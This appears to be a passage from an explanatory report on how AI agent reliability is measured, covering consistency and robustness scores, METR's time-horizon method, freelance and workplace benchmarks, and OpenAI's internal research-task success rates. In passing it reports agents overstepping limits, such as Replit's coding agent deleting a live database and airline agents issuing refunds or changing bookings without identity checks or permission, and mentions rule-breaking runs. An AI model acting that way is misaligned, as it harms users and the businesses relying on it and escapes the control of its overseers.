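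Penalties can make the people who sell or use AI systems bear some of the consequences of errors. Courts can fine lawyers for invented citations, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. But a penalty only works if someone discovers the error, and a patient whose sepsis the model missed may never know that the model was in use.

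### When the alternative is also unreliable

An imperfect system may still be better than what people would otherwise use. If errors are equally harmful either way and someone has to make the decision, the system only needs to succeed more often than the alternative. In the medical trial, about 43% of participants chose the right response, whether or not they used a model. An assistant that raised this to 60% would be a clear improvement, even though two in five participants would still choose wrongly.

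Raji and colleagues distinguish products that work from products that don't, which leaves out such cases. Even the first Epic model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or about one in every 38 patients with an alert. If checking each patient with an alert took ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours for each patient they might have treated sooner. This could be worthwhile for a deadly condition, unless the other alerts led staff to ignore the important ones or kept staff away from sicker patients.

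Buyers have to compare how well the work gets done with the system and without it, because knowing that people make mistakes too isn't enough. The medical trial made that comparison, and the models it tested did no better than the sources people already used. The second Epic model predicts sepsis better than several older scoring methods, but Wong, Currey and colleagues didn't test whether fewer patients die when hospitals use it.

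## How do researchers test whether an agent is dependable?

Researchers test whether an agent is dependable by giving it the same task several times, then rewording the request, making its tools fail or changing the format of its data. Rabanser and colleagues did all of this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The researchers used two benchmarks. Each of GAIA's 165 questions has one short correct answer, but finding it can take web searches, calculations and reading attached files. People typically get more than 90% right. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by another AI model, and it can change bookings or issue refunds. A task counts as a success if the booking records end up correct. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because the others had faulty answer keys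 or ambiguous instructions.

### Running the same task again

Each agent did every task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded on a task, the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all *T* tasks of (2*p* − 1)²:

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p* − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The score is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on the task. This variance is at most 0.25. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

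| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same nine tasks in ten | 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always solves the same one task in ten | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The first two rows show the airline's steady and erratic agents. The agent in the last row is nearly useless but has a perfect consistency score, because it fails on the same tasks every time. Outcome consistency therefore means little without the accuracy figure, whereas pass^5 is high only if the agent is both accurate and consistent.

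Researchers usually estimate pass@k and pass^k from more than *k* runs. Suppose five out of six runs succeed. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every choice includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that when pass@k is well above the success rate of a single attempt, the agent can produce solutions, but not consistently. Developers may see this as a reason to train the agent further, but the gap doesn't predict how well it will do after training.

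An early version of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues used an incorrect formula for outcome consistency. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so a task with four successes and one failure scored 0 instead of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues gave a range of 30% to 75% in their summary for general readers, which is based on that version, and press reports may repeat it. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

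The corrected formula describes the five runs that took place, so it tends to overstate how consistent an agent would be in the long run. The erratic agent would score 0.71 on average over five runs, rather than its long-run score of 0.64. An agent that solved each task half the time would score 0.20, rather than 0.

The researchers also checked whether agents worked the same way each time. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but carried them out in a different order. Their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA, so costs are hard to budget for.

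### Rewording requests and breaking tools

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues changed something that shouldn't matter and compared the agent's accuracy before and after:

robustness = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it.

They cap the score at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. They tested each of these changes separately:

- **Rewording:** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One GAIA example begins "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
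- **Tool faults:** Each use of a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Changed formats:** In τ-bench, for example, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the label "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

The fault test was milder than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that triggers a fault also tries to recover from it up to three times before the agent receives an error. These attempts have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so a fault remains after all three in only about 2% of tool uses (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that used tools ten times per task would receive such an error in about a fifth of its tasks.

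Comparing average accuracy can also hide changes in individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass, and pass ten it used to fail, its robustness score is still 1.

It is also hard to reword a request without changing the task, and an agent may look fragile only because the new wording left out a detail. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of closely related questions to test whether models answer them all correctly. They audited 251 of these sets and discarded 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that had changed the task.

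Real users can run into several problems at once. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also tests repeated runs, rewording and tool faults, and argues that testing each one separately gives an incomplete picture because they interact.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that measures like theirs could have exposed the weakness in Replit's coding agent before it deleted a live database. For example, researchers could have reworded the instruction not to delete anything and checked whether the agent still obeyed. But ten test runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 100 runs.

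### Measuring how bad the failures are

τ-bench counts a correct refund as a success even if the agent never checked who the customer was. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for violations, such as skipping an identity check, charging the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission.

They gave each violation a harm score of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether its severity was low, medium or high. If a run contained several violations, only the worst one counted. The safety score is then

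safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average harm of a violation).

If one agent commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks and another commits a severe one in 2.5%, both score 0.975. The formula weights one severe violation the same as four minor ones, but most companies would accept far more than four misfiled documents to avoid losing a database, so they should also look at the number of severe violations.

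### What the tests found

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which the researchers calculate as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The dashboard gives these scores for the 15 agents across both benchmarks:

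| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but their sensitivity to rewording varied more. On GAIA, some lost almost no accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the questions, while others lost up to a third. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that when an agent misreads a request in τ-bench, it still has only a few actions to choose from, whereas on GAIA it may start a completely different web search.

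Recent models broke rules less often, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers think this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. Another possible reason is that an agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time. Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, which covers only GAIA, lists the same outcome consistency, 0.84, for the most accurate agent (79%) and the least accurate (13%). Over five runs, this score means that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 10% of the time. About 6% of the most accurate agent's successes would turn into failures on a second run, compared with about 39% of the least accurate agent's, so a user would find the least accurate agent much less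 dependable even when it had just solved the task.

### How much depends on the design of the test

Two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, cover only a small part of what agents do, and a single τ-bench task accounts for almost 4% of an agent's score on that benchmark. Some agents also found GAIA's answers on websites that had copied them, which can make an agent seem both accurate and consistent. The researchers blocked the common sources of these copies before producing the final results.

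Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent set-up (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for each benchmark, and another set-up could change the results. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared two set-ups with asking the model for a solution in one go. The test covered six models, with five runs per task. Among tasks that a model had already solved at least once, a set-up called SimpleAgent increased the number of successful runs in 31 cases and reduced it in 12, while another, OpenHands, increased it in 22 and reduced it in 18.

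Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task, a second set of five runs will contain fewer successes than the first about a third of the time. The results for OpenHands could be mostly chance, but the gains with SimpleAgent are harder to attribute to chance. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a larger effect on accuracy. With a set-up based on Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on a benchmark called CORE-Bench that the team declared it solved after correcting a few grading errors.

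The researchers also set the models' temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so at zero the remaining differences between runs come from other causes, such as rounding errors that vary with server load. People who use a higher temperature to get better answers may see less consistency. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, ran at their default settings because users can't choose their temperature.

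The researchers give equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability in the overall score. A reviewer of the early version on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, pointed out that the right weights depend on the application. The reviewer also asked whether some of the measures rise and fall together.

The dashboard's scores suggest that accuracy strongly influences the overall score. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability but only 0.43 with outcome consistency. One reason is that the predictability formula gives an agent that always reports complete confidence a score equal to its accuracy. Such an agent's overall reliability rises as it gets more tasks right, even if it gets no better at recognizing when it is likely to fail.

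The scales also make the two rates of progress hard to compare. The least accurate agent scores 17% on accuracy but 0.69 on reliability, so reliability has much less room to improve. The most accurate agent makes about a quarter as many errors as the least accurate one, while the most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect reliability score is about two fifths of the least reliable agent's. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by less than it does in the raw scores.

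Companies can decide whether to use an agent without a single overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends many of the same measures but keeps them separate and sets a minimum result for each before testing begins. An agent therefore can't make up for poor consistency by handling faults well.

### Do newer models do better?

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed only the original 15 models. *Humanity's First Exam* covers 18 models, most of them newer, but it tests single questions rather than agents that use tools. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly four times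 in a row, and the chance that it would do this for all four questions in a set:

| Model | One answer right | Same question right four times | Whole set right, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfectly consistent on repeated questions, because when it got a question wrong, it usually did so every time. But these failures would be hard to predict from similar questions. Among the 12 best models, when a set of four similar questions had any wrong answers, they were usually all on the same question. The airline could work around its steady agent's failures because they all involved partner tickets, but it couldn't if the agent handled three partner tickets correctly and always failed on a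 fourth that looked much the same.

The researchers kept only questions that had caused at least one failure in a group of earlier models, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so these figures don't show how often the models fail on ordinary questions. Sixteen correct answers in a row is also a demanding standard. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and someone with that success rate would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each.

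There is also evidence that agents are becoming more reliable on tasks they can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026. It considered tasks that a model had solved in at least two of five runs, and found that newer models solved such tasks in a larger share of runs on five of six benchmarks.

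This result differs from the finding of slow progress partly because McFadyen and colleagues leave out tasks the model can't do when they measure reliability, so consistent failure doesn't improve its score. Their test was also more lenient than a task like issuing airline refunds, where an agent can't keep trying until it gets one right. A model could submit many answers in one run and needed only one to be correct, and in some runs it learned whether each answer was correct.

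### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately because an agent may score well on a benchmark and then do much worse when the wording changes, a drop that can't be detected from its accuracy on the original questions. They make this point in reply to the objection that AI models will become reliable as they become more capable, and add that agents are still far from perfect.

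The objection has some mathematical support. If an agent's average accuracy is *A*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*A* − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 98%, it must be at least 0.92. High accuracy therefore guarantees a high consistency score, but not that the agent will handle rewording well or that its remaining errors will be harmless.

Even a small error rate can ruin a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that no model it tested was perfect at every step of any non-trivial task. Accuracy also fell as long tasks went on, from an average of 58% of steps right in the first third to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after a mistake.

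Reliability could also improve quickly even if accuracy improves faster. In their summary for general readers, Rabanser and colleagues note that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think getting from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as getting from 90% to 99%. Their expectation is a guess, and they based the trend on the miscalculated consistency scores.

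### When consistency isn't wanted

Another objection is that people don't always want an agent to be consistent, for example when they use it to brainstorm. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can ignore a measure or give it less weight if it doesn't suit their purpose. They add that an agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit but may adapt less well to unexpected obstacles. They also say training for consistency could discourage a model from finding better methods, and suggest that agents could explore different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan in use.

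Variation between runs can also be a sign that an agent is struggling. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted how many different sequences of actions each of four models used on the same task. When a model used no more than two, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. Much of this difference could arise because models tend to do easy tasks the same way each time and get them right. On the 36 hardest questions, however, three of the four models were right more often when their runs varied. The sample is small, but it suggests that consistency is a poor sign of success on hard tasks, where the agent may be repeating the same mistake.

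## Do test results predict performance in real work?

Researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark, write clear instructions for them and decide in advance what counts as success. Real work often lacks clear instructions and an agreed definition of success, so an agent that does well on a benchmark may do worse in an office. The best-known attempt to express test results in terms of real work is the time horizon. It is the length of task that a system can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, the institute behind the programming trials, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

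### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person by paying skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' relevant experience, to do it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 228 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours.

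An agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are equal to (*h*/*t*)^*b*. If *b* is 0.5, a task four times as long has half the odds of success. Solving for *t* gives the time horizon at any success rate *p*:

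time horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*).

The next table shows what this means for two imaginary agents that both have a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon if *b* = 0.5 | Horizon if *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 37.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 7.4 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 99% | 3.7 seconds | 6.1 minutes |

If an error does four times as much harm as a success does good, an agent is worth using only on tasks where it succeeds at least 80% of the time. For the first agent, those are tasks of up to 37.5 minutes, though a newspaper might describe either agent as able to do 10-hour tasks.

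The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent parts.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is steady or erratic. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell which group a task belonged to would find GPT-5 much more dependable than its average suggests.

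### Why there is no 99% figure

METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80% but not 99%. It explains that an accurate 99% figure would need many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people reliably. Faulty tasks would also have a large effect. If the marking program wrongly fails every attempt at one task in 50, even a perfect agent will score only 98%.

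A METR experiment with results from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, shows how much a few failures on easy tasks can change an estimate of the 99% horizon. METR counted all the model's failures on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes as successes and fitted the curve again. The new curve was steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. By the formula above, the 99% horizon would have risen about twelvefold, from about 20 seconds to about four minutes.

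METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow much like the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. Even if this is right, it wouldn't show how long a task an agent can do today with a 99% chance of success.

### How precise are the estimates?

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and writes that she doesn't take the specific estimate literally. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could double it.

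The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for recent models. METR reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and that it measured human times for five of those and estimated the other 26. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

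A few tasks can therefore change the result a great deal. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that a researcher's estimate is usually within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look more capable than they are. Correcting for this might reduce those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible.

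A different correction has the opposite effect. METR averages completion times from only the successful human attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Scoring decisions can matter even more. METR (2026) reported that its June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on whether rule-breaking runs counted as failures or successes.

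The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This makes sense because an error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't affect how fast they grow. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. With its current set of tasks, METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days with its earlier set.

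The same proportional increase in time horizon can also mean different amounts of progress, depending on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their question is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

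### What changes outside the test

A task that METR counts as two hours long would often take less time for someone who already knows the project. The people METR timed had never seen the tasks, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. If an experienced employee works twice as fast, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to about six hours of that employee's work.

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. The instructions include everything the agent needs, and a program can check the result. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, drawing on earlier conversations and doing work that no program can check. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

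Developers may also have improved models most on the kind of work that tests measure. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and is easiest when a program can check the result. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster recent progress on three measures that mostly concern programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

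METR tried to measure some of that work in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks that a program can check, progress continued along the exponential trend.

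These two tasks are too few to show how well AI exercises judgement in general. METR's staff also judge test designs strictly, because designing tests is their job. But a company that wanted to hand such work to AI would have to satisfy judges like them.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it. In August 2025, it published a comparison of the two methods on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote code for each task, and the code passed the tests that the projects' developers had written 38% of the time.

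METR's reviewers then read a sample of the code and found none that the projects could accept as it was. The code often worked as intended, but it lacked adequate tests of its own, had poor documentation or didn't follow the project's style. METR estimated that fixing these problems in code that had passed the developers' tests would take 20 to 30 minutes, or about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

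Both scores are useful, depending on what the user will do with the code. When the code passes the tests, someone who plans to finish the work themselves could save up to two thirds of the time, minus the time it takes to read the code and find what is wrong. Someone who wanted to add the code to a product without looking at it would have had no usable results. With only 18 tasks, the true pass rate could be from about 20% to 60%. The model is also long out of date, so these figures don't apply to current agents.

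The reviewers' standard was demanding, since maintainers of well-run projects often ask human programmers for changes too. A fairer comparison would have the reviewers judge human code the same way, without telling them who wrote each piece.

### Would a client accept the work?

The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

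The best agent at the time, Manus, produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Others handed in incomplete work, damaged files or work of poor quality. These agents are more than a year old, so their scores from late 2025 don't show what agents can do today.

OpenAI's *GDPval*, published a month earlier, gave a very different impression of models from the same period. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take about seven hours on average, and produced their own answers. Other experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

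The results differ partly because the two tests count success differently. A preference doesn't show how bad the losing answer was, so a model can beat a professional in half of its attempts and still produce something unusable in many of the others. A client may also reject work slightly better than average, or accept work slightly worse. *GDPval* also supplied all the necessary information at the start, and its tasks mostly required documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit language models better than animation or architectural drawings.

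Time horizons would have predicted both results poorly. METR's estimates at the time were 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1 and 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With *b* at 0.6, roughly its value for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives Opus 4.1 a 31% chance on a seven-hour task, compared with its 47.6% on *GDPval*. It gives Sonnet 4.5 a 26% chance on an 11.5-hour task, but the model scored 2.1% on the *Remote Labor Index*. The comparison is rough, because neither test uses a pass mark like METR's and one typical length can't represent a whole set of tasks. But the errors are in opposite directions, so no single correction for the difference between tests and real work would fix both. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to an AI's chance of success unless the tasks being compared involve the same kind of work.

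### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

Some AI companies now measure how well agents do the work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results grouped by how long the tasks would have taken a person. The last two rows of the table below each apply METR's formula to one of these groups, using the geometric midpoint of the group's time range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

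| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon in October is less than a fifth of the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from eight months earlier. But it doubled in about five months, a similar rate to METR's horizons.

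Technology commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sweeping conclusion from OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google. He argues that AI performance on real work has fallen far behind the forecasts people base on METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. He calculates that by September the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI.

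Naam got the figure of 26.7 hours by converting an index of other benchmarks, not by measurement, and it is well above the 16 hours at which METR considers its own estimates unreliable. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, six times Naam's estimate for OpenAI. Newer models probably have longer horizons, so the true gap may be larger than sixfold, but there is little evidence that it is close to 133-fold.

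Naam's other claim, that performance on real work is improving much more slowly, depends on which success rate he uses. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Agents became better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. However, both 80% figures are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more, and the slope of each curve depends on only two numbers. Measuring the success rate on tasks of 10 to 20 minutes would test the claim better than extrapolating from longer ones.

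OpenAI cautions that its own measurements don't isolate improvements in the technology, because researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents. The figures understate progress if researchers became more ambitious as agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents are good at. The human times are estimates, because nobody did the same tasks by hand.

OpenAI also had to decide which tasks succeeded. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that the success charts in an earlier report, from September, left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

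A task can still succeed if the agent needs human help. According to the same newsletter, OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. In that report, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because that rate excludes any task in which a person had to step in. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight needs the unaided rate, but users who are available to help can expect a higher one.

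Success rates also vary widely by kind of work, which the average does not show. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. With the same agents, a team whose work was four fifths monitoring and one fifth serving code would have a success rate of 68%, while a team with the opposite mix would have a rate of 36%. Monitoring may involve shorter tasks, which would explain part of the difference, but a manager choosing what to delegate would still find these two figures more useful than the average.

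### When tests make AI look worse than it is

A test can also underestimate an agent. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench, the agents' accuracy and calibration both improved.

Calibration improved because a wrong answer key makes justified confidence look like overconfidence. Suppose an agent handles 90% of requests correctly and says it is 90% confident in each. If the keys for 12 of 50 test tasks mark every answer wrong, including the right one, the agent will score about 68% and seem overconfident by about 22 points. A company might then reject the agent, or its developers might train it to express doubt about correct answers, even though its confidence was accurate.

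Errors are common even when test designers are careful. When METR revised its original set of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed 53, so two fifths needed some correction. Some had confusing descriptions or faulty marking programs, which can lower agents' scores, while others let an agent pass without doing the intended work, which raises scores. METR also corrected some of its figures for how long the tasks take humans.

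A mistake in the analysis, like a faulty task, can make agents look more or less capable than they are. In March 2026 METR corrected a setting in its curve-fitting program that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

An agent can also fail because of its set-up, for example when it uses up its allowance of text or when the software connecting it to its tools breaks down. METR tries to find and fix such problems before the main test by running each model on a small, separate set of tasks and adjusting the set-up. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o and o3 scored slightly lower, although the models hadn't changed. The differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the horizons.

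Wrong answer keys matter more as agents improve. When agents pass 40% of tasks, a test with 5% faulty tasks still separates good agents from bad ones. When the best agents pass 95%, all of their remaining failures may be errors in the test. A buyer who sees two agents score 94% and 95% on such a test learns very little about which is more reliable. The quickest way to find out more is to read the failed attempts.

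### When a test score carries over

A test score is most likely to predict performance in a job when the test contains the same kinds of task as the job, in similar proportions. If the proportions differ, a buyer can multiply the success rate for each kind of task by its share of the job and add up the results, as in the example of the two teams at OpenAI. This only works if the test's publisher reports separate results for each kind of task. It also fails for kinds of task that the test leaves out, and *GDPval* and the *Remote Labor Index* show how much results can differ between kinds of task.

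The test's definition of success also has to match the user's. Suppose an agent's code passes automatic tests 80% of the time, and reviewers would accept 60% of the code that passes. The agent then produces code that is ready to use on only 48% of tasks. A buyer can estimate the acceptance rate by having someone review a few dozen samples that passed, which is much cheaper than building a new test.

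A test should give the agent the same information and help it would have at work. Some tests give it too much, such as the full scenarios that the models received in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Others give it too little, for example when the agent can't ask a question that an employee could have answered. The test should also use the same model, instructions and tools that the buyer will use.

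Few published tests meet all of these conditions, so most buyers can't assume that a model will succeed as often in their own work as it did in the test. Comparisons between successive models tested in the same way are more reliable, because many errors affect all the models alike. If a new model's horizon is twice as long as the old one's, the new model will probably do better on similar work, even if both horizon estimates are wrong. But this is less certain when people work with the model, as the *ChatBench* experiment showed.

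A company can avoid much of this guesswork by testing the agent on a sample of the company's own past work, for which it already knows what a good result looks like. Mass General Brigham did something similar when it ran the sepsis model with its scores hidden from staff. A random sample of 50 tasks would estimate the success rate to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell 79% from 25%, but not 90% from 95%. The sample has to include tasks that staff found awkward or abandoned, because otherwise it will be another benchmark that is easier than the job.

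## Can an AI system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Testing an agent on a sample of a company's own work shows how often it fails, but not which of its next answers will be wrong. If the agent could give each answer an accurate confidence score, people could check the doubtful ones and accept the rest. Researchers have four main ways of getting such a score:

- They can look at token probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next, and an answer made of likely tokens counts as confident.
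- They can ask the model how likely it is to be right.
- They can run the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree.
- They can train a separate model on past successes and failures to predict whether an attempt will succeed.

Token probabilities partly measure a model's confidence in its wording, which differs from confidence in the facts. Companies often don't release these probabilities for closed models, so *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on five open models. The models worked as agents on difficult research questions, searching the web and producing a confidence estimate at every step.

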